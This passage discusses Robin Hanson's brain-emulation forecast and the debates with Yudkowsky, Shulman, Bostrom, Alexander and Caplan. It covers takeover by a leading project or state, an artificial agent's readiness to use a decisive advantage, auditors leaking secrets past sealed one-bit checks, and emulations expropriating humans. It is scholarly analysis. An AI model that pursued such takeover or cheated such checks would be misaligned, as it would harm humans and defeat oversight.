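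Hanson worried that such stories could cause the conflict they describe. In *Total Tech Wars*, he argued that any major technology can look like a fight for survival, and that if enough people believe it is one, they stop sharing and trading and it becomes one. Yudkowsky answered that this applies only in some cases. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can pull far ahead even without sharing. If it is steeper, sharing keeps everyone close, but a party that grows alone can dominate as its growth compounds. If it comes in large enough jumps, one party can take over even if everyone had been sharing until then. He put nanotechnology in the middle case and self-improving AI in the last.

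An emulation economy that doubles monthly is the middle case in this classification. It grows fast enough for a closed project to pull far ahead, but its workers are ordinary human minds and others could copy most of the improvements. Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling fears therefore applies especially to his own forecast.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011), the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought the result probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

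### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

Hanson had doubted that copies of one person would stay united, since even twins fight and ideological movements split. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups that stay united. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

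Such a group could save an emulation when it was most alert and productive. For each short task, the group would start a copy from that saved state and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Any firm could train several emulations and copy the best, but a superorganism could train thousands or millions of copies, copy the best and delete the others. When wages are close to running costs, even a modest productivity advantage lets one group outbid others for hardware.

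Some emulations might accept deletion because they believe they would survive through their copies. This belief wouldn't be strange, since more than a third of the philosophers in a 2009 survey leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Other emulations might accept deletion out of loyalty, as some soldiers accept death, especially if their copies would carry on their projects.

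Hanson's own forecast includes a milder version of this. In his book, emulations do most work through copies that start in the morning and end or retire when the workday is over, and they think of the lost hours as something they chose not to remember. But giving up a day's memories is a much smaller sacrifice than letting most of one's group die in a war.

Shulman thinks superorganisms might accept even devastating retaliation. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but sure to lose 90 per cent of its own population when the other retaliates. Ordinary people would see this as a 90 per cent chance of death, but members of a superorganism might see it as closer to routine deletion, because the group could replace its losses as it built new hardware. With monthly doubling, a group that lost nine-tenths of its members and equipment would regain its old size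 in about 3.3 months.

The threat of retaliation would then be a weaker deterrent. However, Shulman expects the winner to rebuild with the spoils of war, and a strike that completely destroyed the enemy would leave few spoils. The example also leaves out the possibility of a third power. If that power had been the same size as the attacker and kept growing at the same pace, it would stay ten times as large as the attacker after the war. Several independent powers could therefore discourage such an attack even if two could not.

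The same unity could help rivals keep agreements. Two governments that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams, made up of copies from both sides, into each other's territory. The inspectors would see the same evidence, and any of them could raise the alarm. They would be limited to short public messages and regularly reset to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't carry military secrets home. Shulman thinks a network of such agreements could grow into a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest decision-maker.

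A singleton could come from a treaty or from conquest, and it could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Shulman concludes that superorganisms raise the danger of a world government with terrible values but lower the danger that unlimited competition gradually destroys what people care about. His argument depends on regular resets, which stop copies from drifting apart but erase what they have learned. Resets therefore suit guards and inspectors better than researchers or generals, who have to keep learning.

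### Which technology arrives last

Hanson argued in *Total Tech Wars* that the transition could go relatively smoothly if scanning and cell models became good enough well before computers became cheap enough. Everyone would know how to make an emulation, but running one would cost too much. As computers got cheaper, emulations would gradually replace workers, starting with the best paid.

If the cell models come last, computers will already be cheap, so a single team that makes the final breakthrough could immediately run huge numbers of emulations, or a few very fast ones. Hanson agreed that such a team could gain enormous wealth. Shulman's and Yudkowsky's scenarios are also most plausible in this case, so the three disagree much less about what would follow than about how likely this case is.

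In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible histories, randomly varying how much detail an emulation needs and how quickly each technology improves. Computing was the last technology to be ready in 56 per cent of them, the neuroscience behind the cell models in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. With older data on computing power, neuroscience was last in 51 per cent and computing in 32 per cent. Sandberg says the results depend heavily on his guesses, so they don't show which order is more likely.

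The number of emulations a project could run depends heavily on whether computing or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. If computing comes last, a million dollars buys at most one emulation at human speed, so a project with a billion dollars' worth of computers could run no more than a thousand. If neuroscience comes last, a million dollars might buy a thousand emulations, and the same project could run a million. Some of Sandberg's simulations give billions of emulations per million dollars, though he is unsure how seriously to take them.

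The order also affects how much warning people get. If computing comes last, emulations of small animals work first, and everyone can see human ones coming. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could follow a long period of apparent failure, when few people are still paying attention. If scanning comes last, the early economy may depend on copies of very few people, even if many firms own the copies.

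Advance warning of cheap emulations could set off a race between governments. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, Miller supposes that a group with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours and runs the first emulation at a tenth of human speed. This emulation is useless as a worker, but it proves that cheap ones are coming. Miller expected governments to respond by spending trillions on a race, in which the American and Chinese militaries would take risks that both would avoid if they could agree to slow down. The rivals would then be at similar stages, which makes a takeover by one of them less likely, but they would also have strong reasons to stop sharing their work.

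### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the length of the transition with the gap between projects. If the transition takes days or weeks and the projects are months apart, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects go through it together and none gains a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. If the length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

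Hanson's forecast leaves open whether one project could take over. He expects the changeover to take about five years and projects to be one year apart, so rivals should overlap. But growth is fastest at the end, when a lead of even a few months would be a large advantage.

Bostrom also asks whether a leading project would use its advantage. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and didn't use it to conquer the world. He thinks an artificial agent might be less hesitant, because it could lack the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain human governments. A state run by Shulman's superorganisms might have a similar unity of purpose.

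An advantage could also arise peacefully. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the country leading in AI might outgrow all others without breaking any international norms. This is easiest if larger economies grow faster, as in Roodman's smooth growth curve. With his estimate of that effect, a country that starts 10 per cent larger than its rival would be about nine times the rival's size by the time it had grown a thousandfold. Under steady exponential growth, it would still be only 10 per cent larger. The calculation assumes the two countries share nothing. If ideas crossed borders freely, both would benefit from the size of the whole world economy, and the gap would grow much less.

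It is harder to show that a lead becomes decisive in a slower transition. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once argued from historical cases that this could happen even if AI resembled an industrial revolution sped up ten to a hundred times. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* calls one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offers an improved version.

A company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. It would start too small, depend on too many suppliers and need customers, and its government would probably intervene before it got that far. Hanson's arguments work well against a takeover by a company but less well against one by a large state, which could start with several per cent of the world economy, seize the computers and factories on its territory, and keep a new method secret for months.

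A sudden breakthrough in cell models, plentiful computers and production that needs few imports would all help a single state take over. Its rivals would have a better chance of stopping it if computing were the last required technology to mature, if several countries could make advanced chips, and if investors everywhere owned shares in the leading projects. They would also have to act quickly, because an economy that doubles every month would be eight times as large if a coalition took three months to respond.

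## How mistakes would be corrected at emulation speed

A correction that takes three months may come too late to stop a rival that grows eightfold in that time. But in those three months, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have the equivalent of 250 years to think. They could fix some mistakes within minutes, but others would still have to wait for slow physical steps.

### What speed costs and what it buys

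Faster thinking adds little to growth by itself, because an emulation costs more to run at higher speeds. Hanson lists the belief that it adds a lot among the "myths" about what makes economies grow. Speed does help with work that has to happen in order. A thousand programmers can't write a program a thousand times faster than one, because much of the work depends on earlier parts, but one fast emulation could do ten years of work on it in less than four days. In the book's *Introduction* and first chapters, Hanson expects managers and software engineers to run faster than other workers. Firms would also speed up any team that fell behind, so more projects would finish on time, though not necessarily on budget. Correcting a mistake also mostly has to happen in order, since someone has to notice a fault before anyone can look for its cause or test a remedy.

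The typical speed is a compromise, because emulations much slower than 1,000 times human speed would see their jobs change before their careers ended, and much faster ones couldn't meet colleagues across a city without delays. *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, puts the typical speed within a factor of four of 1,000 and suggests that it may slowly fall as cities grow. The table shows what this range means if the economy doubles every month.

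| Calendar time | Doublings | Growth in output | Subjective time at 250 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 4,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 | 2-fold | 21 years | 83 years | 333 years |
| One year | 12 | 4,096-fold | 250 years | 1,000 years | 4,000 years |
| Two years | 24 | 17 million-fold | 500 years | 2,000 years | 8,000 years |

To an emulation running at the typical speed, two calendar years would feel about as long as the time since the early Roman Empire. But the first emulations would run at close to human speed, so early rules about who owns a copy, or who may delete one, might come from people with no extra time to think about them.

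### Clocks that don't speed up

Planners would wait 83 subjective years for a factory that takes a month to build. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review*, his 2016 review of Hanson's book, that a one-hour hypersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would last about forty subjective days.

Planners could skip the wait by running more slowly. At a millionth of human speed, the month would feel like less than three seconds to them, while the city's other residents would live through 83 years. If the planners stayed at full speed, a career of 100 subjective years would last about five calendar weeks, so those who approved the factory would be close to retirement when it opened.

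A simple formula shows how much speed helps with different kinds of mistake. If finding and designing a remedy takes W of subjective time, the emulations run at speed factor s, and the physical steps take P of calendar time, one round of correction takes

T = W / s + P

The next table applies this to four illustrative cases.

| Mistake | Thinking and discussion | Physical steps | Rounds a month at human speed | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times |
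|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 2 weeks | none | 2 | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| Badly written law | 2 years | none | 0.04 | 42 | 420 |
| Weak machine part | 1 year | 3 days | 0.08 | 9 | 10 |
| Flawed factory design | 2 years | 1 month | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

Software, law and the organisation of firms could go through dozens or thousands of revisions before the economy doubled. A factory design would go through about one, and running its designers ten times faster would make almost no difference, because physical steps such as setting concrete would take just as long. Small devices fall in between. Emulations could inspect and repair tiny machines quickly, because a robot body that feels natural to an emulation at 1,000 times human speed is about two millimetres tall.

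Rapid growth spreads a physical mistake more widely but also makes it easier to outgrow. Suppose builders use a flawed factory design everywhere for three months before they can replace it. Seven-eighths of all factories will then have the flaw, because the economy has grown eightfold. But if every new factory is sound from then on, the flawed ones will make up only about 11 per cent of the total three months later, even if nobody repairs or removes them. This dilution doesn't help if the damage accumulates, as waste heat does, or if new factories have to remain compatible with the old ones.

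Thinking quickly also helps less against mistakes that spread just as quickly. If swindlers and investigators both run at 1,000 times human speed, a fraud that takes five years to uncover today would still last five subjective years and do five years' worth of damage to the emulations it affects. Leibo, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about AI agents, which already trade too fast for people to oversee directly and could create risks for the whole economy.

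### Restoring and testing minds

Archived copies are most useful when something goes wrong inside a mind. Hanson expects employers to revert a depressed or lovesick emulation to a version saved before the trouble began. Courts could also use archives to establish what someone knew or intended at the time of a disputed act.

An archive doesn't help if the fault was already there when the brain was scanned. Restoring an old version also erases whatever the worker has learned since, which might include the reason for the breakdown. An employer could do this to a worker who had discovered a dangerous defect and become too upset about it to work.

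Trials in simulation could reveal some of these faults before a firm made a million copies. In Hanson's forecast, emulations agree to be placed occasionally in simulations they can't tell from reality. Employers use these simulations to test loyalty and to see how workers behave in rare emergencies. Workers in a strange situation suspect a test, so they are especially reliable when the situation is real.

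This suspicion does little to prevent everyday misconduct. A manager who slightly exaggerates the sales figures every afternoon is in an ordinary situation and has no special reason to suspect a test. Testers can also check only for problems they have thought of.

Testing an institution is harder than testing one worker. Hanson thinks it would usually be far too expensive to fill a virtual world with intelligent background characters, since each needs its own mind. A full trial of a new banking law for a billion emulations would need roughly another billion to play the customers. A trial with a thousand would be affordable but could miss a financial panic that starts only in a large market.

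### Auditors that last a day

Today, an inspector who reads a company's private files may later reveal its secrets. Hanson would give the job to a "spur", his name for a copy that lasts only one workday. A police spur could search private records, report any crime it found and then end, along with its memory of everything else it had read. This would make it much easier to check for hidden fraud or breaches of safety rules.

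Two spurs could also settle a question that depends on a secret. They would enter a sealed "safe", where one would show the other the evidence, and only a yes or no would come out. A firm could use this to convince a regulator that its product was safe without revealing the design.

Hanson's blog post *Bits Of Secrets* describes ways to cheat. If the safe also reported how confident the visitors were, or how long they had talked, one of them could leak part of the secret through that extra output. He therefore recommends a fixed running time and a one-bit answer. Even then, one visitor could reveal inside the safe that it had committed to harming the other unless it got the answer it wanted.

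A one-bit answer also leaves out why a product failed and how to repair it. The spur that knew the reason no longer exists, so the next inspector has to start again.

Copies of one auditor also tend to miss the same things. If three independent auditors each overlook a certain kind of fraud one time in ten, all three will overlook it once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one such auditor, given the same records, might all overlook it almost one time in ten. Copies might also be lenient with members of their own clan. Hanson considers clan nepotism a more serious problem than family nepotism is today and thinks it could make professional experts less trustworthy. Checking would work better with auditors from several unrelated clans, even if one clan had the best record.

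### Rival cities

Hanson expects the emulation economy to eliminate unproductive firms and practices faster than today's economy does. Customers can leave a wasteful firm, and rivals can copy a better method. This competition can expose a mistake that nobody inside the firm noticed or wanted to admit.

Competition between cities corrects mistakes more slowly if cities keep their methods and the better-run ones outgrow the rest. Suppose a bad institution makes one city grow 10 per cent more slowly than a rival that doubles every month. The city's size relative to its rival would halve in ten months. That is a short time by the calendar, but typical residents would experience it as more than 800 years under the bad institution.

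The number of rivals may also be small. Today, according to *Brain Emulation Economies*, doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 10 per cent but raises the cost of traffic congestion per person by 34 per cent. Emulations could meet in virtual reality, so they could have the benefits of huge cities without most of the congestion. Hanson forecasts a few city-states and thinks there might even be only one. Its residents would then have no other city to compare it with, and nowhere to move if its government made a serious mistake. *Variations* adds that growth might fluctuate more than today, because so much of it would depend on a few cities.

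### Betting on policies

In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen, and the price of a bet gives an estimate of the outcome's probability. Hanson has long advocated decision markets, which compare the results that traders expect with and without a proposed policy. A city could use one to choose between two cooling systems before building either. This would partly make up for how slowly physical results arrive, because the city could act on traders' judgement long before it had any.

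Traders would still learn slowly who was good at predicting factories. A bet on next month's output from a new factory would pay out after 83 subjective years, which is most of a career. They would learn much sooner who was good at predicting software.

Markets are also more reliable when traders make different mistakes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) analyses AI software that shops on people's behalf. Prices still reflect what people want if the market is large and the software's mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the software has a systematic bias, prices can become misleading. The same reasoning suggests that traders from one emulation clan could profit from another clan's bias, but nobody would correct a bias that all the leading clans shared. Most members of those clans would be workaholics who loved their jobs, so they might all underestimate the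 harm done by overwork.

Even a perfectly accurate market can only predict how well a policy will serve a given goal. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as combining values and information. He wants to reform how it gathers information but not how it chooses values. In the book, he suggests that competitive cities and clans might use decision markets to pursue profit or long-term influence. A market that predicted only profits would not show whether a policy raised them by making workers miserable.

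### Harms that pay

Competition removes waste because the wasteful firm or city bears the loss. It can increase waste when most of the loss falls on others. Suppose there are ten equal-sized cities, and a new process raises the output of any city that uses it by 2 per cent, but its extra heat lowers output in all ten by 1 per cent. Each city does better by using the process, whatever the others do. If all ten use it, each gains 2 per cent but loses 10 per cent, so all of them end up worse off.

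A single government over all ten cities would have good reason to ban the process. Concentration makes those who cause damage more likely to suffer from it, but it also leaves fewer rivals to expose a bad institution.

Hanson forecasts several harms that could benefit those who cause them. Clans could profit from favouring their members. Shifting coalitions of clans could gain control of firms and cities, causing much lobbying and disruption. Thieves could steal copies of minds to enslave them, torture them or learn their secrets. He suggests remedies for some of these harms, including strict rules against nepotism and measures to limit coalitions. But he acknowledges in the book's second chapter that behaviour can spread because it succeeds in competition, even if it leaves life as a whole worse off.

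Alexander thinks Hanson relies too much on competition to produce good institutions. He compares this with a 1900 forecast by the engineer John Watkins, who expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. English still has all three more than a century later, partly because dropping them would help only if nearly everyone did it together. Some institutions Hanson hopes for, such as limits on clan coalitions, could fail for a similar reason, especially if the coalitions had to approve the limits.

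Slavery is a harder case because the owner gains and the victim can't leave. Caplan argued at Econlib (2016) that people would copy the most robot-like workers and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details wrong. Hanson accepts that slavery is possible but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit, since owners would have to pay the running costs anyway. This argument is strongest when wages barely cover those costs. Hanson allows wages of up to about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, and at that level an owner who paid no wages could save up to three-quarters of the wage bill.

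### Why limits on copying are hard to enforce

Falling wages are another result of decisions that make sense for each employer. A limit on copying could keep wages higher, but Hanson says it would require strong global coordination and intrusive surveillance, because anyone with spare hardware could secretly make a copy.

He doesn't think weaker limits would partly solve the problem. A rule that restricts most people's copying favors those who can evade it, and their descendants make up a growing share of the population. If a government hands out permits according to political power, the population fills up with people who are good at gaining and keeping power.

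Growth at emulation speed makes evasion much more serious. Suppose cities with 99 per cent of the world economy agree to double only every two months, while the remaining 1 per cent continues to double monthly. The holdouts' economy would be as large as everyone else's in about 13 months. By then, the agreement would have given typical emulations more than a thousand subjective years to find something better. An agreement that some cities evade could still be valuable if its members used the time well, although they would have to deal with a rival growing stronger.

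### The ascended economy

Alexander argues that competition could gradually remove what makes emulations human. He calls the end point an "ascended economy", an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its staff with robots and its chief executive with business software. Eventually other automated companies own it, and its batteries power trucks that carry raw materials between factories. Each replacement makes the company more profitable, but in the end nothing it does benefits a person.

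Emulations could move in the same direction through small changes to their minds. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one part of the brain without the bodily side effects. They could test each change on thousands of copies and restore any that were damaged. In Alexander's worst case, an employer controls the part of a worker's brain that produces pleasure. The worker might then never want to think about anything except the job, and so wouldn't complain or strike over conditions that looked terrible from outside.

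Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits usually exist because they are useful. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities, and love can help workers build lasting relationships. He expects employers to adapt the existing human mind rather than strip most of it away. He added that Alexander, who combined a demanding job with a great deal of writing, was just the kind of worker an emulation economy would want to copy.

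This reply is convincing for managers, inventors and others whose work requires broad judgement. It is less convincing for the spurs that Hanson expects to do most of the work, many of them on tasks that last about a subjective hour. According to his book, fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, or 6 per cent over that hour. A tired spur doesn't need a break if its employer can end it and start a rested copy, and it has no time to benefit from a lasting relationship. A reader of his reply pointed out that if one altered emulation did the same work with 10 per cent less computing, its copies could quickly take over an entire industry.

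Employers may have only a limited set of such changes to choose from, and *Variations* suggests that the set would grow slowly and might not add much value. Hanson limits his reply to the early emulation era and offers no "long term assurances". His defence of breaks and love also depends on their being productive, so competition would favour removing them if an employer found a way to do without them.

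Alexander qualified his argument in a follow-up, *Ascended Economy?*, which assumes automated companies instead of human-like emulations. People would have to found the first companies, and later ones would exist to supply them, so the economy should go on serving human owners unless something went wrong. Two companies could accidentally form a closed loop in which one sells steel to the other and buys mining robots from it. The economy could also drift away from people's wishes if each company served its customers slightly imperfectly. If each of a hundred layers of suppliers preserved 99 per cent of the wishes passed to it, about 37 per cent would remain.

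Alexander was more worried about regulation. Companies already look for loopholes and influence the agencies that supervise them. An automated ride-hailing service could run on rented computers in many countries, take payment in digital currency and have no office or executives. A government could arrest the programmer without stopping the service. Alexander still saw one advantage over a sudden leap to superintelligence, that "we could see it coming", but he doubted that people would be in a good position to respond.

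In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg takes seriously the possibility that the ascended economy could make the things that give humanity value disappear. He adds that researchers don't yet have good tools for analysing it, since mainstream economics mostly studies the existing economy. The dispute between Hanson and Alexander therefore rests largely on guesses about which human traits would remain profitable.

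### Small changes that become permanent together

The correction tools in Hanson's forecast work best when someone can point to a particular mistake. His 2021 blog post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* describes changes that are harder to undo because they build up from many small, connected local choices. People adjust their plans and even their desires to what others do, and within a few decades their choices often add up to a change that society could reverse only with enormous effort.

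Hanson was criticising a proposal by the philosophers Toby Ord, William MacAskill and others. They proposed that humanity first secure its survival and then avoid irreversible decisions while it worked out what was valuable, perhaps for centuries or even a million years. Hanson replied that preventing all irreversible change would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. He added that people might grow used to the static society, and that it could last forever if any small group could veto its end.

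His argument makes mistakes in the emulation era look harder to correct than the archives suggest. Suppose a change now takes about 30 years to become irreversible. If that depends on how long people have had to adapt their habits and expectations, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would reach the same point in 11 days. If it depends on economic growth, they would reach it after two doublings of the economy, which would take two months.

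If firms in a city gradually switched to a more obedient clan, each firm could at first easily hire someone else. The switch would become harder to reverse as other firms designed their tools for the new workers, courts adapted their procedures, and rival clans lost their training and savings. Restoring an old copy of every worker wouldn't undo the contracts, buildings and habits that had formed since the change. There might also be no single decision for auditors to examine or traders to bet on.

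Hanson accepts that society might temporarily slow a few kinds of change to think about especially important decisions. Emulations would think so fast that a one-week pause before building a new type of plant would give a typical one 19 subjective years to examine the design. But a city that stopped all growth for that week would end up about 15 per cent smaller than if it had kept growing, so it would have a strong reason to wait only if its rivals did too.

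## What ordinary humans could still control

In the week an ordinary human has to examine a design, a typical emulation would have 19 years. Humans would live through the whole emulation era in a year or two, so they would have to make most of their important choices before it began.

### The warning period

Hanson gives his most detailed timetable in his IEEE Spectrum article. He expects output to be doubling every year within three years of growth clearly departing from its usual ups and downs. In the two years after that, it might grow a million-fold. That is 20 doublings, or an average of one every five weeks, although output would be doubling only once a year at the start of that period.

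The table fills in the years between, assuming that the growth rate climbs by a steady percentage within each of the two stages.

| Year after the first clear signs | Growth in output | Doubling time at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 per cent | 6 years |
| Second | 20 per cent | 2.5 years |
| Third | 58 per cent | 1 year |
| Fourth | 7-fold | 2 months |
| Fifth | 150,000-fold | 10 days |

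People could mistake the first year for an ordinary boom, since world output grew by about 6 per cent in 2021 as countries recovered from the pandemic. By the third year the change would be obvious, but only two years would remain, and nearly all the growth would come in the last one. Official statistics would also fall behind, because the first estimate of American output for a quarter comes out about a month after the quarter ends. If output doubled every month, the economy would by then be nearly five times as large as the estimate implied.

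Hanson's other estimates for the length of the changeover range from five years to about a decade. They depend partly on the starting point, because growth might look normal for some time after the first emulation worked. If a ten-year changeover kept the table's proportions, the economy would reach annual doubling after six years instead of three. There could also be less warning. The 2008 timetable assumes a change as gradual as the industrial revolution, and Hanson notes that a change like the arrival of farming would be more sudden.

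### How long human institutions take

Laws, treaties and court cases usually take years.

| Process | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's lawsuit against Google over copied software code | Filed August 2010 | Decided April 2021 | 10 years 8 months |
| The European Union's general data protection law | Proposed January 2012 | Applied from May 2018 | 6 years 4 months |
| The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer | Talks opened December 1986 | In force January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
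| The American bank rescue law | Proposed September 2008 | Signed October 2008 | 13 days |

The lawsuit took longer than any of Hanson's figures for the changeover, and the data protection law took longer than his five-year figure. If governments opened talks on a treaty like the Montreal Protocol in the first year of his timetable, the treaty could take effect in the third, before annual doubling began. If they waited until output was doubling every month, the emulation era would probably end before the treaty took effect.

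The bank rescue shows that a frightened legislature can act within half a month, but US Treasury officials had sketched a rescue plan that April, five months before they needed it. The Montreal negotiators also had a head start, because chemists had warned about the ozone layer in 1974 and governments had signed a framework agreement in 1985. Hanson likewise told Klein that people should prepare for emulations now and then wait, because if they put off preparing until the signs are clear, they may have too little time to respond.

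Human institutions would lose influence once the era began. Hanson expects firms and cities to put fast emulations in key positions, which would sideline slow human committees and regulators. Voters would have few chances to object, since the whole era could pass between two American presidential elections.

### Everyone retires at once

In his talk, Hanson says that all humans would have to retire at the same time. As a group they could live well on their capital, but Hanson (2016) warns in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. He expects some societies to protect them and others not to, as in the past.

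Retired humans would live far from the emulation cities and control most of the rest of the Earth. Hanson thinks emulations could easily buy that land but would only bother to secure energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. However, an economy that doubled monthly might need solar panels on all the world's land within nine months. Humans could charge enormous rents for the land, but they couldn't keep it as it was while growth continued unless energy efficiency improved very quickly.

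Ownership might also give humans less control than it seems to. In his review at Econlib, Caplan compares humans to shareholders, who don't do the work but are "ultimately in charge". Hanson replied in the comments that controlling emulations might be hard, and pointed to how little control stockholders have over public firms. Votes would give humans even less power. Hanson expects emulation democracies to weight votes by speed. If humans voted under the same rule, eight million typical emulations would have as many votes as eight billion humans, and he expects the number of emulations to grow towards trillions.

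### Why emulations might leave humans alone

Hanson bases his hope for human safety on a comparison with today's retirees. Workers could kill retirees and take their savings, but they don't, because many have retired friends and relatives and because the theft would threaten the legal, financial and political systems everyone relies on. Emulations don't expect to become human, but most expect to retire to a slower speed, which would leave them vulnerable in the same way. In *Human Legacies*, Hanson says the main long-run danger to humans is war or revolution among emulations. Slow emulation retirees would face this danger too, so they would be humans' allies in keeping the peace.

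The comparison appeared before the book in Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law To Values*, which likens living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need neighbours who obey the law and respect property, but they can tolerate large differences in values. More recently, guive's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems with property rights would have a reason not to rob humans, because whoever violated one group's property rights might violate another's next.

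How well this works depends on who would gain from breaking the rules. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* treats stealing property as profitable if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. Retired humans would produce very little, so the cost of stealing would have to protect them. Suppose humans own a share f of all wealth, and seizing it would cause enough fear and disorder to destroy a share d of all wealth. Emulations as a group would then gain whenever f is larger than d. This protection is weakest at the start, when humans own almost everything and only the loss of almost all wealth would make the seizure unprofitable. If humans' share fell to 1 per cent, losses of just over 1 per cent would be enough.

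A government can also take one group's property without alarming everyone else. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII's government closed about 800 English monasteries and other religious houses under acts of Parliament and took all their property. Many of the monks received pensions, and other landowners bought much of the land. Property law stayed in force, and the buyers had a new reason to defend it. Emulations might dispossess humans in the same way, by passing a tax that only humans had to pay.

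Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* suggests ways to make this harder. The two groups should live intermingled, settle disputes through the same institutions, and have as few formal legal differences as possible. Hanson's forecast fits the first condition badly, because humans live far from the emulation cities and think about a thousand times more slowly than most of their residents. In the IEEE Spectrum article he argued that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate humans, since wars today happen mostly between separate nations and ethnic groups, but humans and emulations would look much like separate nations.

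Friendships with emulations would also be hard to keep up. A sentence that takes a human five seconds to say would last 83 minutes for a typical emulation, and a month without a call would last 83 years. Hanson expects emulations that deal with humans to run at human speed, so some ties could survive, but these emulations would have little in common with the fast ones who run the cities.

### Caplan's calculation

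Caplan argues that Hanson's reassurance fails because emulations live through so much history in so little calendar time. Suppose each generation of emulations has a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity. Caplan puts the resulting chance at about 40 per cent per human year. If p is the chance per generation and n is the number of generations, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

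If p is 0.5 per cent, a result of 40 per cent requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, each generation would last ten subjective years. If generations last 25 subjective years instead, there are only 40 in a year, and the chance falls to 18 per cent. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the book, most emulations experience a thousand years over two human years, which would halve the number of generations to 20 a year.

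| Subjective years per calendar year | Length of a generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 years | 100 | 39 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1,000 | 25 years | 40 | 18 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 500 | 25 years | 20 | 10 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 1,000 | 100 years | 10 | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

In the last row, a generation is a full emulation career of about a century, which may better measure how often the people in power are replaced.

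The answer depends even more on the 0.5 per cent chance of expropriation per generation, which Caplan doesn't derive from anything. With 40 generations a year, a chance of 0.05 per cent per generation gives a 2 per cent chance per year, and 5 per cent per generation gives 87 per cent. Caplan's figure isn't obviously too high, because it implies one expropriation in about 200 generations, or 5,000 years with 25-year generations, while the oldest English monasteries lasted less than a thousand years.

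The formula also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others. The real risk would probably depend on lasting features of the society, such as how its courts work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the institutions are fragile, with a 5 per cent risk per generation, and a 90 per cent chance that they are completely safe. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 per cent on average, but the risk over 40 generations is 9 per cent instead of 18. It can never exceed 10 per cent, because there is no risk unless the institutions are fragile.

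Caplan thinks the risk would rise over time. In a later summary at Econlib (2016), he argues that within a few generations emulations would develop a separate identity and social network, which could lead to violent conflict with humans. If the risk starts at 0.5 per cent and each generation's risk is 5 per cent higher than the last one's, the cumulative risk over 40 generations is about 46 per cent. Assuming independence could therefore make Caplan's estimate too high or too low, depending on whether shared institutions last longer than emulations' sense of kinship with humans.

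In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic but replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. Hanson said he had called a peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope", which was quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the era even if humans survived it. In his talk, he told the audience to worry more about not knowing what comes after the era than about whether humans would be safe during it.

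In his rejoinder at Econlib, Caplan wrote that his argument implied humans were likely to be "wiped out one year into the Age of Em", and asked Hanson what was wrong with it. That overstates his own calculation, which gives humans a 60 per cent chance of getting through the first year. Extermination also goes further than expropriation, though people without wages might not survive losing everything they own. Caplan doesn't expect either outcome, because he thinks emulations would be too docile to pose a serious threat.

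### Many trials for emulations, one for humans

Emulations could revise a bad law dozens of times in a month. But each revision would put human property at risk again, and humans would have only one set of assets and no archived copies of themselves.

Emulations and humans would therefore judge a law's record differently. After a law had protected humans for six months, an emulation would consider it thoroughly tested, because 20 generations would have passed at its speed. Humans would have had only those six months under the law, and if it failed in the seventh, they might never get a second chance. The time needed to bring a legal claim would also count against them. If a person took a month to find a lawyer and file a case, a typical judge would see it as a complaint about something that happened 83 years ago. By then the new owners might have sold the property many times, and the officials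 who took it would probably have retired.

### What people would have to settle beforehand

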